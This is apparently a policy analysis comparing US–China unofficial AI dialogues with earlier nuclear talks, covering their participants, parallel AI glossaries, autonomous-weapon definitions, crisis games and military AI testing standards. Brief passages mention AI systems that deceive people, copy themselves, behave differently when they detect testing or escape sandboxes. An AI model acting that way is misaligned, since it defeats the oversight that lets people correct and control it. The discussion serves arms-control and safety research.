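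The people were different again. Carnegie's speakers, Scott Singer and Sam Winter-Levy, came from its technology programme. CISS sent Dong Ting and Lu Chuanying, both members of its team for the Brookings dialogue. None of the four attended the 2020 nuclear workshop. Carnegie has the strongest nuclear record of the American institutions whose AI dialogues are described here, but it assigned the AI talks to other staff.

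Some organisers of AI dialogues have no evident connection to the nuclear series. The Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs, for example, held the third meeting of an AI dialogue with Americans by video in February 2025. According to Tencent News' *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue* (2025), its delegation included Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, and scholars of technology policy.

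DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) describes another series of unofficial talks, which is harder to classify. It took up AI in about 2018, a year before Brookings and CISS began. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first head of the Pentagon's AI centre, joined in about 2020, when the group was working on definitions and a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons. It later worked on standards for testing military AI and for investigating accidents, and planned to take up chemical and biological weapons next. The American members met Pentagon officials before travelling to Thailand in May 2024 and arranged to meet them again afterwards.

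One participant recalled that an expert had proposed AI as a new topic for the series, which suggests that the series already existed. If so, it was an older security dialogue that turned to AI, unlike the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. DefenseScoop does not name the organisers or the earlier topics, so it is unclear whether the series had discussed nuclear weapons or whether CACDA was involved.

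## Three views of what the AI talks inherited

Few veterans of the nuclear talks joined the AI dialogue, so what the two share is mostly a way of working. Each series relies on private meetings with mostly the same participants each time, long discussions of definitions, exercises based on hypothetical crises, and the freedom of governments to disown the results. Supporters think nothing better is available when two governments distrust each other. Critics of the nuclear series think it allowed China to talk for fifteen years without committing itself to anything. Other writers accept unofficial talks but doubt that diplomats and strategists are the right people to discuss a technology that private companies build.

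Hardly anyone has directly debated what the AI talks inherited from the nuclear talks. Veterans of the nuclear talks wrote about nuclear weapons, the organisers of the AI dialogue defend their own project, and most critics of US–China AI diplomacy are writing about official talks. Each of the three views therefore combines claims by people who were not responding to one another.

### The inheritance helps

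The case for building on the nuclear talks starts with how long they took to become useful, as participants needed years to sort out basic terms and to speak unscripted. Yao, in the Roberts volume, attributes the personal trust they eventually had to almost the same group meeting twice a year. Santoro and Gromoll add that officials would need to speak "the same conceptual language" if they ever held talks of their own, so the experts were also doing some of the officials' preparation.

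This trust and vocabulary belong to particular people and fade when those people stop meeting. On this reasoning, it is wasteful to start again with strangers for each new technology. Some of the nuclear veterans thought along these lines in 2020. Dunn wanted a revived Track 1.5 dialogue to cover AI, missile defence, space and cyber wherever they affected the nuclear relationship. Li Bin had a more specific reason. Countries race for new technologies partly because they fear that whoever gets there first will keep extending its lead. If going first turned out to bring little advantage, Li argued, the race would be unnecessary, and dialogue would at least help each side understand the other's anxiety.

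Brookings and CISS put together a new group instead, so its members defend the method rather than the nuclear community. They also rely on another premise, that rivals can base talks on mutual interest. In the Brookings podcast from Geneva, Edelman said that the two governments do not trust each other on AI or many other subjects. But both worry about terrorists or criminals using AI to build biological weapons or attack computer networks, and about stumbling into a war. Edelman's precedent is the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow sometimes managed to discuss matters of great importance to both.

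Fu Ying gives a similar account of the dialogue in *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, writing that the scholars kept going while trust between the two countries declined. Fu also draws on a book about AI by Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and two co-authors. The three thought that nations could never trust each other absolutely but could reach some mutual understanding. They hoped talks would at least give the two countries a shared strategic vocabulary and a better idea of each other's red lines.

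Some of the people who run the dialogue do talk about trust. At the Brookings webinar in 2025, Xiao said the experts had built it, and Meserole described the task as creating high trust in a low-trust environment. This is consistent with Edelman's account if Edelman means trust between governments and they mean trust between experts. Governments that distrust each other can still let their experts meet, and the experts get more out of the meeting once they trust each other.

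Hass and Edelman also offer a general defence of Track II. Hass had often heard, in government and since, that people outside government could contribute little, and he asked Edelman to respond. Edelman, who has also worked in government, conceded that outsiders cannot claim more access than officials have, but said they can offer better ideas than officials would otherwise have. Officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues" or 50-page studies of every question. A Track II group does, and it can look for places where the two countries' policies might overlap. Governments can then adopt some of its suggestions or deny any part in them. Edelman compared this with the UN expert group on cybersecurity, whose members tried to anticipate where policy was heading and left governments free to walk away.

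Jack Shanahan, the retired general who took part in the talks in Thailand, told DefenseScoop that Track II participants can have candid discussions that their governments might not be able to have. Xiao argues that if governments are not yet ready to discuss military AI directly, academics should do the research beforehand.

Supporters also ask for patience. Hass says progress over seven years has been "very jagged", with some meetings that seemed to achieve nothing and then sudden jumps. Fu points out that nuclear arms control came only after years of scholarly debate and long negotiations between Washington and Moscow. Li Bin thinks official and unofficial exchanges between American and Chinese experts contributed significantly to the preparation of two agreements involving China, the treaty banning nuclear tests and the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme.

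The best argument against all this came from Chinese participants in the nuclear talks. The Americans used to say that small cooperative steps at the working level would build confidence, which would then spread up to the leaders. According to Roberts, the Chinese replied that confidence spreads from the leaders down, and that cooperation between experts can do harm if the leaders are still suspicious. They cited the exchanges between weapons laboratories in the 1990s, which ended in accusations of spying.

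Their later experience supports their view. Chinese experts seem to have agreed unanimously that Beijing should accept the American invitation to official talks on strategic stability, and the Party rejected their advice. If leaders can reject even unanimous advice, understanding between American and Chinese experts may not matter much. Even Dunn, who wanted the talks to resume, thought they would achieve far less unless the two presidents first committed to changing course.

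Li Bin's account also casts doubt on the claim about vocabulary. Li says that AI, space and cyber had received "little or no attention" in the nuclear dialogues, although Yao includes them among the topics discussed. If Li is right, the nuclear community had plenty of practice in defining terms but few definitions useful for AI.

Supporters can answer that they never promised to sway leaders. The Chinese participants in the 2020 workshop particularly valued having experts who could explain American moves to the leadership. Such experts are useful when leaders decide to talk, even if nobody can say when that will be. This defence is reasonable but hard to test. If progress comes in sudden steps, a breakthrough could follow any fruitless meeting, so no number of such meetings would show that the method had failed. The AI dialogue is now in its eighth year. Roberts could see the limits of the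 nuclear series by its fifth year, and it continued for another ten.

### The inheritance brings back the impasses

American critics of the nuclear series objected that Chinese officials used the experts' talks as a reason not to hold talks themselves. Santoro and Gromoll describe how the Chinese explanation changed. At first Beijing said the time was not right. It did not want nuclear weapons to define the whole relationship, and it expected the Americans to press for information about its forces. After many more American requests, Chinese participants began to say that official talks were unnecessary because the two countries already had a regular and successful Track 1.5 dialogue. This excuse became stronger as the unofficial talks went better.

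The critics also think the arrangement favoured the more secretive side. In 2010 Beijing wanted a detailed briefing on the Nuclear Posture Review, the document that sets out American nuclear policy. Washington tried to use this as leverage by offering the briefing only through official channels, but Beijing declined. Santoro and Gromoll assume the Chinese were confident they could learn what they needed elsewhere. By 2013 the Obama administration had waited two years for a reply to its invitation to official talks on strategic stability. It also remembered three earlier false starts, after high-level agreements in 1991, 1996 and 2006.

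If no officials are waiting for the results, experts have little to do at the next meeting except go over the same ground. Most of Dunn's list of what "worked less well" fits this pattern. The group was good at exposing differences, for example over mutual vulnerability and Chinese secrecy, but not at finding ways to reduce them. The two countries missed chances to reassure each other, including over THAAD, an American missile defence system in South Korea. The Chinese kept saying that the time was not ripe for official talks, and the Americans never found out why or when it would be.

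American agencies ended the series because they would not accept it, in Roberts's words, as "a permanent alternative to Track 1". Some critics went further and told Roberts privately that talks about stability and restraint belonged to a past era. They wanted the United States to focus on deterrence and long-term competition.

Applying this argument to AI is an inference, because no named critic seems to have made it about the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue. The argument would be roughly that Chinese experts spend years discussing human control and other risks with well-connected Americans, and Beijing learns how Americans think and gets some credit for engaging, while Chinese officials promise nothing. The scepticism Hass has heard is about Track II in general, and he does not name the sceptics.

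Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, comes closest to being a named source for this view. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), he said that an official dialogue matters a great deal because it shows that Beijing's leaders have given "that kind of green light". Someone who believes this should expect less from talks without that approval. But Chan was arguing for official talks and did not criticise the unofficial ones.

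Other sceptics have the opposite worry, that talks will lead to commitments. *AI Dialogue with China*, from R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, welcomes dialogue but advises the United States to sign nothing. It cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 as warnings. Japan left the naval treaty system in 1934, after the other members had spent years planning their fleets around its limits. The Soviet Union signed the convention and secretly built a huge biological weapons programme. R Street argues that an AI agreement would be open to both kinds of failure, because nobody can tell a research programme that complies from one that cheats. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, also told the Brookings audience that arms control was the wrong framework for AI at this stage, and suggested standards, principles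 and guidelines instead.

If R Street is right, experts who talk without committing anyone are doing what they should. But this does not fully answer the critics of the nuclear dialogues, who complained about the lack of official talks, not the lack of a treaty. R Street itself wants crisis channels like the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which only governments can set up.

The main weakness of the argument, when applied to AI, is that Beijing has not avoided official talks. It announced an official AI dialogue after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Washington had issued no matching statement, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the planned talks one of the summit's most important achievements, according to a May 2026 newsletter, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts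 are cautiously optimistic*. Fu says that the American administration shows little willingness to discuss AI governance with China. After Xi's visit to the United States in September, the Chinese Foreign Ministry said the two sides had agreed to establish the dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026), a notice for a November event, describes both as moving forward.

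A critic could reply that agreeing to talk commits governments to little. Presidents Bush and Hu agreed on an official nuclear dialogue in 2006. The two defence ministries held one seminar, in April 2008, and an American arms sale to Taiwan then derailed the follow-up.

That warning about the new AI dialogue is fair, but it does not show that unofficial talks cause official ones to fail. Many of the Chinese experts wanted official nuclear talks, though Roberts suspected that some of them mainly wanted another platform for criticising American policy. One complained to the Americans that Beijing "was not listening to us". After the unofficial series ended, more than three years passed before the two governments formally met on arms control. Beijing may have found the unofficial talks a convenient excuse, but it evidently did not need them to refuse official ones.

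The Chinese participants in the 2020 workshop thought the Americans were letting "the best become the enemy of the good". In their view, unofficial talks had several uses, and it made no sense to give them all up because one hope had not come true. Whether Americans find this persuasive depends partly on which side they think learns more from the talks. Some nuclear experts thought China did. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026), the former officials emphasise what Washington can learn from official AI talks about Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities.

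### AI needs different people and formats

Governments own nuclear weapons, so officials and officers can speak about them with authority. Edelman pointed out in the Geneva podcast that AI is different. Some people at the UN want an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, but Edelman noted that intergovernmental bodies do not usually invite companies or civil society. This is awkward for AI because the private sector invented it, with a lot of help from universities, and no state has a monopoly on it.

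AI is also harder to observe. According to Fu's summary, Kissinger and his co-authors stressed that weapons factories leave physical traces, whereas people can develop and run AI programs anywhere with a networked computer. Nuclear experts know how to count missiles and inspect sites, but much of that knowledge has no obvious use for AI.

Xu and Sun (2024), in *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue*, apply this reasoning to unofficial talks. They say that most participants in recent Track II dialogues on AI were foreign policy and military professionals, with few scientists or people from industry. They think this narrows the discussion to geopolitics and national security. They suggest that scientists could turn it towards shared technical problems, such as safety benchmarks and testing methods, and would be less inclined to make everything political. Companies could explain how people develop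 and use the technology. Xu Yanzi works at a technology policy institute in Washington. Sun Chenghao works at CISS, one of the institutions that run the AI dialogue, so the criticism comes partly from an insider.

Lu Chuanying, who studies cybersecurity, reached a similar view by comparing AI with cyberspace. Diplomats spent years on norms for responsible state behaviour in cyberspace. Lu said at the 2025 webinar that, without the technology to verify compliance, governments ended up accusing each other of breaking the norms. Lu thought AI safety offered a better starting point because it is more technical and nobody wants AI to get out of control.

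Other supporters of this view are writing about official talks, so their arguments apply to Track II only by analogy. They often cite the first official US–China meeting on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. R Street also blames the choice of diplomats over engineers, and worries that Washington is repeating the mistake by putting the Treasury in charge. Hass calls the meeting "shambolic" because the two governments had not agreed on an agenda or expected results. These explanations overlap but suggest different remedies. Singer wants the US government to work closely with AI developers, while Hass wants diplomats to prepare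 better.

Matt Sheehan, who works on Chinese AI at Carnegie, gave the Brookings audience examples of what technical people could discuss. They could compare ways of assessing the risk that people lose control of an AI system, or of testing a system that may behave differently once it detects that it is being tested. They could also discuss how to build "sandboxes", closed environments that a model cannot escape. Sheehan thought such exchanges could make AI safer without binding either country to limits.

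The nuclear exchanges give some reason to doubt that scientists would keep politics out of the AI talks. The exchanges between weapons laboratories were highly technical, but politics still ended them within a few years. AI developers also have valuable secrets, many of which their governments regard as a matter of national security, and companies have commercial reasons to prefer some rules to others. Engineers from a private laboratory also cannot say when an army would let a machine select targets, or how a government would react if the machine made a mistake, because states decide those things even when the laboratory built the software.

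Supporters have partial answers. Singer acknowledges that companies have their own interests, and proposes limits on what each side reveals. The two sides could discuss how to organise "red teams", groups that deliberately try to make a model misbehave, but should not share the prompts they use to extract sensitive data, or specialised biological knowledge. Chan suggests starting with "selective sharing" about incidents, including ones that are already public. These proposals don't settle the military questions, but Xu and Sun want to keep the people already in the talks and add scientists and companies. Fu recalls Kissinger arguing for a similar mixture at a 2019 forum in Beijing, where he said technologists and policy experts had to discuss AI together.

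The contrast with the nuclear talks is also weaker than it seems, because both nuclear delegations included people from weapons laboratories. By that standard, inviting people who build advanced AI models would follow the nuclear example.

### Where the views part

Someone can therefore believe, as Edelman does, both that the nuclear method is worth keeping and that AI calls for different people. Edelman defended Track II early in the Geneva podcast. Later, in an answer about global governance, Edelman said that there is no state monopoly on AI and predicted that US–China conversations would stay at the forefront of global discussion. Xiao's proposals from May 2026, as the newsletter reports them, are a similar mixture. Xiao thinks a sweeping agreement is unrealistic and recommends narrow topics. The proposals include scenario exercises and work on terminology, which are familiar from the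 nuclear talks, and technical exchanges on how to evaluate AI safety, which are the kind of thing Sheehan and Singer want.

It is harder to reconcile the method's supporters with the critics of the nuclear series. More engineers would not satisfy someone whose complaint is that nobody present can commit a government. More officials might, but they would make the talks less deniable, which is what Edelman values about them. The disagreements come down to four questions:

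- **Does work on vocabulary lead to agreement?** Supporters expect shared terms to make agreement possible. Critics expect the two sides to understand their differences better and keep them.
- **Do the old disputes return?** If the trouble lay in the relationship between the two countries, or in the format, arguments over transparency and trust should reappear with AI as the subject. If it lay in nuclear weapons themselves, they may not.
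- **Who must be in the room?** The candidates are experienced strategists, officials who can act on what they hear, and the people who build AI systems. Small private meetings cannot hold many of all three.
- **Do unofficial talks lead to official ones?** Edelman and Xiao think experts can prepare the way for governments. The Americans who ended the nuclear series thought the experts had given Beijing a reason to stay away.

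## Whether shared vocabularies and crisis exercises produce agreement

Participants in both the nuclear and the AI talks define terms and simulate crises. Both sides have published their definitions, so these are easy to check. There is less evidence from the exercises, mainly participants' recollections and a paper on testing military AI.

### The nuclear glossaries

While participants in the Beijing and Hawaii dialogues were arguing over "deterrence" and "strategic stability", a separate group of scientists decided to compile a dictionary. Scientists from the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, and the Chinese Scientists Group on Arms Control had been meeting for almost 20 years. They knew each other well and used interpreters, but they still found that they understood the same terms differently. They agreed on the project in April 2006, and the Chinese scientists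 drew up the first list of terms. After three joint meetings and many rounds of email, they published the *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* in 2008.

Most of the compilers' roughly 1,000 terms needed only a translation. Some had a single meaning in one language but several in the other, so the compilers wrote a common definition and printed it in both languages. Others had several meanings even within one language, for instance one among soldiers and another among diplomats. For these, the compilers usually agreed on a translation but printed the different interpretations. If the two sides could not agree on a meaning, the compilers wanted each side to at least understand how the other used the word.

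The index includes "deterrence", "nuclear blackmail" and "strategic stability", but the National Academies planned to define only about 100 of its terms. The project was separate from the Beijing and Hawaii dialogues, but some of the same people worked on it. Roberts reviewed the draft for the American side, and Hu Side and Sun Xiangli were on the Chinese team.

The governments of the five recognised nuclear powers, the P5, later produced their own glossary. They agreed on the idea in London in 2009 and set up a working group led by China in 2011. The P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* (2015) has 227 terms in four languages. The National Academies say their own glossary led to this one. In the European Leadership Network's *Overcoming disunity* (2020), officials from the five countries instead traced the idea to US–Soviet treaty negotiations. Both accounts may be right,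 since the five borrowed definitions from several earlier glossaries.

Some countries without nuclear weapons were disappointed that the glossary reused existing definitions, and they complained that it lacked vocabulary about disarmament. One official replied that adopting an existing definition was useful because it reaffirmed earlier work. Reusing definitions is reasonable for a term such as "ballistic missile", but it doesn't help with terms the five countries have never agreed on.

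The section on strategic policy in the 2015 edition of the P5 Working Group's *P5 Glossary of Key Nuclear Terms* has one entry, "nuclear parity". The 2022 edition added 60 terms, three of them on strategic policy: "de-target", "nuclear declaratory policy" and "positive security assurances". Neither edition's section on strategic policy defines deterrence or strategic stability. Most of the other terms concern reactors, nuclear materials, inspections and testing. The governments agreed mostly on technical terms, and both editions state that the definitions commit nobody to anything.

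### How a joint AI glossary became two lists

Like the P5, whose example had encouraged Xiao, the AI teams at first planned a joint glossary. Their terminology group held its first meeting by video on 10 August and, according to CISS, discussed the framework and a list of entries. In September it compared 25 entries on both sides' lists. The experts agreed to settle the principles of a joint glossary before publishing it, according to *CISS Holds the 2nd Meeting of the Terminology Working Group* (2023). In Bali the following June, Dong Ting of CISS and Jackie Kerr of the National Defense University led a session in which participants explained and discussed 23 terms.

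The two teams then published separate lists: Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), released on 30 August, and CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024). The lists have the same five headings, from weapons to the relationship between humans and machines, and largely the same entries, but each team wrote its own definitions. The Americans relied heavily on Pentagon documents. The Chinese drew on military reference works, national technical standards and a paper their government had submitted to the UN. Brookings describes the lists as "parallel" and says they should help each side understand exactly what the other means. Brookings does not mention the earlier plan for a joint text.

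None of the three nuclear veterans on the Chinese side is among the 14 members of the CISS working group. The group does include two retired senior colonels and two researchers from the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese military university.

Both teams have since added terms. They had concentrated on weapons and command until the Munich round in February 2025, where they proposed 20 terms about AI risk and each defined nine. The American nine include "strategic stability", which had caused much trouble in the nuclear talks. The American usage of this term has changed too. Brookings now defines it as a temporary condition in which neither side has a rational incentive to use military force against the other. This definition covers any use of force rather than only nuclear strikes, and it leaves out arms racing, which was part of what Americans meant by the term in the nuclear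 dialogues.

On 20 January 2026, the American and Chinese teams both published definitions of "loss of control". The American team defines it as a situation in which people cannot direct or oversee an AI system, for example because it deceives them or copies itself. The Chinese team's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (CISS, 2026) notes that Chinese writing on AI has no established definition, so it starts from the ordinary meaning of "control". It then distinguishes two aspects. One is that a machine no longer operates according to its rules or people's wishes, and the other is that people can no longer manage it.

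Only the second is close to the American definition. If a military drone strayed from its route but its operator could still shut it down, this could count as a loss of control under the Chinese definition but not under the American one. If the two governments agreed to notify each other whenever they lost control of a military AI system, they would have different ideas about when to notify the other.

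### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The difference is greater for autonomous weapons, and it matters more because governments have been discussing limits on them at the UN. The American team uses the Pentagon's definition, which covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The definition explicitly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override.

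The Chinese list has no equivalent one-sentence definition. It quotes the paper China submitted to the UN in 2022, which divides autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" and "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has at least these five characteristics:

- It is lethal.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the mission.
- Nobody can stop it once it has been activated.
- It kills regardless of the conditions, the setting or the target.
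- It learns from its surroundings and extends its own functions in ways people cannot predict.

An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it remains under human control, people can intervene at any time, and it complies with the laws of war.

A hypothetical drone finds and destroys tanks by itself while an operator watches and can call it off. It is an autonomous weapon under the American definition, but it is not an unacceptable autonomous weapon under the Chinese definition, because the operator can stop it. The table applies both sets of definitions to this drone and three other hypothetical weapons.

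| Weapon | American definition | Chinese categories |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that attacks only when an operator approves each target | Not autonomous | Acceptable, if it complies with the laws of war |
| Drone that chooses and attacks tanks itself, with an operator able to call it off | Autonomous | Acceptable, if it complies with the laws of war |
| Missile that searches for enemy radars and attacks them, and that nobody can recall | Autonomous | Neither: nobody can stop it, but it does not kill regardless of target or learn |
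| Lethal machine that nobody controls or can stop, that kills regardless of target and learns unpredictably | Autonomous | Unacceptable |

Suppose the two presidents promised not to use "lethal autonomous weapons" but left the term undefined. The promise would cover the last three weapons in the table under the American definition. A Chinese official using the UN paper could say the promise covered only the last one, which few armies would want. China could then keep its tank-hunting drones and believe it was complying, while the United States accused it of cheating. If the United States applied the Chinese reading to its own drones, China could make the same accusation.

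The definitions also have different purposes. The Pentagon uses its broad one to decide which weapons need special rules. It requires that people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of these weapons, but does not ban everything it calls autonomous. The Chinese paper separates what governments should prohibit from what they should regulate, and warns that general prohibitions could weaken countries' legitimate defences. A better translation would not settle the matter, because each definition already contains a view about what governments should restrict.

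The Chinese wording is sometimes the stricter one. For "meaningful human control", the American team requires operators to make informed decisions, to know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and to have proper training and a tested weapon. The Chinese team notes that scholars invented the phrase and that it is not an official military term. It takes the phrase to mean that a human confirms critical steps, such as verifying the target and carrying out the strike. A commander who studied an area carefully before sending in the tank-hunting drone might meet the American conditions, but the Chinese definition seems to require someone to confirm the target before the drone fires.

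### Whether two lists amount to a glossary

Jeong and Yeo, in *Preventing Blind Trust*, rightly object that the dialogue has not produced a mutually agreed glossary, but they are wrong that the American list omits meaningful human control. Supporters have sometimes made the lists sound like a single document. Forrest, whose foundation helps fund the dialogue, called them a "common glossary" at the January 2025 webinar. In the China Daily report *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*, Xu (2025) described a "shared glossary" that gave experts a common framework.

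At the same webinar, Dong answered that the experts wanted to find out where and why they saw risks differently, as well as to agree on definitions. Hass added that they were not looking for the lowest common denominator. This describes the lists fairly accurately, and the example of autonomous weapons shows that identifying differences can be useful. But the working group had intended to publish a joint glossary, so this answer also presents missing the original goal as a strength.

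The nuclear scientists combined the two approaches in a 2008 book, which printed agreed definitions where they had them and different interpretations where they did not. The AI teams could have done the same for at least some terms. Both, for instance, describe unmanned systems as electro-mechanical systems that carry out missions with no human operator aboard. The Chinese scholars may have found it harder to accept a new joint definition of autonomous weapons, because their government had already taken a position on these at the UN.

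The parallel lists, though, are better than the P5 glossary in one respect, because the AI teams included difficult terms and published their disagreement, while the five governments agreed on a text but largely avoided the difficult strategic terms. A diplomat who read both lists would know not to sign anything about "autonomous weapons" without a definition. Neither Brookings nor CISS has reported that a negotiator has used the lists this way.

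Meserole recalled that before the early rounds, each team also sent the other memos on what it understood about AI, and thought the most useful ones covered how AI systems fail. People who wanted to deploy military AI quickly could argue that the other country did not understand the dangers and would not use safeguards, so caution would only put their own side behind. The memos gave the experts evidence against this argument. It is unclear whether that evidence reached anyone deciding how fast to deploy such systems.

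Shanahan, who took part in the separate talks in Thailand, also found that writing helped. The Americans and Chinese had been talking past each other about lethal autonomous weapons, and understood their differences only after both sides put their views "down in print". Even simple words could cause confusion. For example, Americans might say "system" where the Chinese term translated as "platform".

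### Playing out a crisis

Schneider, who designs the exercises for the AI dialogue, told the webinar that they were meant to get people away from their scripts, much as tabletop exercises had done in the nuclear talks. The first exercises were simple hypothetical cases for discussion, and even the earliest included the use of AI with nuclear weapons. Schneider had wondered whether the group was ready to discuss that, and found that it was.

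Over time, the cases expanded to include accidents with conventional weapons, disinformation and whole military campaigns. The Americans and the Chinese each wrote some of the scenarios, and their choices showed which dangers worried them most. When the group could meet in person, Schneider turned the scenarios into games and put Americans and Chinese on the same teams. Schneider also took care that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident.

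In Bali in June 2024, the participants worked in groups on crisis scenarios involving different uses of AI. They discussed what might go wrong and how to manage each crisis and keep it from escalating. CISS did not publish the scenarios or the groups' conclusions, so outsiders cannot tell whether the Chinese and American participants wanted to respond in the same way.

Lu Chuanying, who has played several of the games, told the webinar that the games had shown that AI in battle can provide better information more quickly but also adds uncertainty, which can lead to escalation. Lu remembered almost everyone stressing that humans must stay in the loop, meaning a person must be involved in the machine's decisions.

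Such agreement is encouraging but not surprising. Schneider chose accidents that neither country would want, and hid who was responsible. Human control is easy to favour in a game like that, but might be harder to favour in a war over Taiwan if one side thought it would lose the battle by waiting for a human decision. Schneider said the games had also revealed disagreements and misperceptions, but gave no examples.

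### From a dead pilot to testing standards

The talks in Thailand are a clearer case of an exercise changing what people discussed. An American participant, a former senior official who spoke anonymously to DefenseScoop, described a tabletop exercise between two invented countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land. One country's AI weapon hits the other's aircraft and kills the pilot. Nobody ordered the attack, and the algorithm is at fault. The players must try to convince the other country of this.

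They could not. The participants soon realised that in a tense relationship, each side would assume the killing was intentional. A government could hope to show that it was not only if it had already done a great deal of work on safety standards and on making its technology transparent. A promise to use AI responsibly would not help, because a government that had ordered the attack could have made the same promise.

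According to the former official, the Chinese participants had preferred to begin with broad principles, and the exercise was "a big eye-opener" for them. The group then discussed how armies should test such weapons and who should investigate an accident. Neither China nor the United States would let the other's investigators examine its weapons, so the group looked for standards by which a country could credibly investigate its own accident and keep the weapon out of service until it had fixed the fault.

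This is one American's account, and it is flattering to the Americans. The Chinese may have had other reasons for accepting more detailed work. The discussions also went badly at times. When the group considered acceptable error rates, a Chinese participant suggested that 75 per cent safety was enough, then asked whether the harm was "one dead American". The former official thought this might have been a joke.

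By May 2024 the American members hoped to complete a set of testing standards in Thailand. That December, *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, presented the results of nearly two years of unofficial discussion and drafting. An organisation called INHR hosts the full paper. CNAS does not say who organised the talks or connect them to those in Thailand, but the subject and dates match so closely that the paper very probably came from the same process.

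American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed the paper. Earlier meetings had included an American delegation, a Chinese delegation and an international delegation with members from Europe, Asia, Russia and elsewhere. The participants included computer scientists, lawyers and people from companies, as well as former diplomats, military officers and intelligence officials.

They begin by explaining why AI needs different tests from other weapons. An AI system may go on learning after an army has deployed it, so a test it passed last year may say little about what it will do today. It also depends on data that may be incomplete or that an enemy may have corrupted. The paper then sets out 22 practices. Many of these give engineers and military testers fairly specific instructions:

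- Test a system in conditions as close as possible to those in which it will operate, including harsh and unpredictable ones.
- Check how well people and the system work together, as well as how well the system works.
- Look for hazards again before using the system in a new setting.
- Identify errors that could be catastrophic, especially in strategic command systems, and plan how to prevent, detect and correct them.
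- Make sure that tests can show whether the system complies with international humanitarian law.

The experts agreed more firmly on how to test a weapon than on what governments should do. They say that governments should learn from one another and publish some of their testing methods. But on the question raised by the Green-Land exercise, what a government owes its neighbour after a weapon kills someone, they say only that governments and international agencies should "consider establishing standards" for investigating serious incidents. They also ask governments to consider which practices could go into a binding agreement.

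It is still a more substantial agreement than the AI glossaries, because people from several countries, including China, accepted a single text. The subject probably helped, since engineers in every army want weapons that work and can discuss test conditions without settling whether autonomous weapons are legitimate. CNAS does not report that any government has adopted the practices. The American members' contact with the Pentagon shows only that officials heard about the work.

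### What the Brookings and CISS delegates propose

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has also moved from discussing terms to discussing possible measures. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sisson proposes a model, and three other members of the two delegations respond. The four published the piece together, but it contains no text that all of them endorse.

Sisson divides a crisis involving military AI into four phases. In the first, a technical failure or a government's decision to use AI dangerously triggers the crisis. A military platform then acts, the action has effects such as deaths or damage, and the harmed country responds. If the response also relies on AI, there are new opportunities for failure and the crisis may get worse.

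Governments cannot prepare for every possible cause, so Sisson suggests three ways to decide which to deal with first. They could multiply the probability of each crisis by its seriousness, although there is no accepted way to estimate the probability. They could count the foreseeable ways each kind of system might cause a crisis, but they would miss some. Or they could start with the technologies closest to deployment, but they would have to predict how quickly each will develop. Sisson does not think any of these is clearly best, but argues that this is no excuse for doing nothing.

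Kahl, who leads the American delegation, points out a problem for any agreement. An inspector cannot easily tell a drone that uses AI from one that does not, and the same software may run on civilian and military networks. Letting the other side look closely enough to check could also expose military secrets. Kahl therefore favours steps that do not depend on inspection, including:

- a common list of types of AI failures and incidents
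- exchanges of testing principles and procedures, but not of code
- notice of peacetime exercises that use AI, such as those with drone swarms
- standard ways to communicate when an AI system does something unintended
- a promise that a human will authorise any use of weapons in routine encounters between the two militaries
- a promise not to use AI to interfere with the other country's nuclear command systems

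Several of these would directly address the Green-Land problem. Kahl also wants the two countries to define what counts as intentional or accidental "disruption" or "destruction" of a system's function. Although the dialogue had already worked on vocabulary for years, its measures would still need new definitions.

Sun Chenghao of CISS agrees with much of this. Sun proposes error logs that record how AI systems fail, advance notice of AI deployments, reports after operations, and joint crisis simulations. Sun also argues that human control is symbolic when the person nominally in the loop only approves what the machine recommends and has no real chance to intervene, an issue the glossaries do not settle. Sun wants countries to be able to show that human control is genuine, and would apply the strictest rules to nuclear command and to identifying targets in lethal operations.

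Sun argues that even the best technical measures will not last without political trust, legal norms and restraint in the arms race. Xiao goes further and calls rebuilding basic trust "the only viable path forward". Xiao describes the relationship as a security dilemma, in which each country makes itself less secure by trying to protect itself, and lists American export controls and technology alliances among the causes. Kahl proposes that the two countries start without waiting for trust, taking useful steps that neither would regret and building a foundation for wider talks in the process.

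Sun's practical proposals overlap with Kahl's, and Xiao accepts Sisson's technical discussion as a good place to start, so the division is not simply between Americans and Chinese. A glossary entry for "red line" would evidently be useful, because even the two Chinese authors use the term differently. Sun means military uses of AI that everyone should forbid, while Xiao means sensitive areas in which the two countries cannot cooperate, marked off so that they can work together elsewhere.

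### Whether the methods came from the nuclear talks

The idea for the AI glossary has a documented source in the P5 nuclear glossary, but the Beijing and Hawaii dialogues produced neither that glossary nor the scientists' dictionary. The AI teams developed the parallel format themselves, publishing two lists instead of one.

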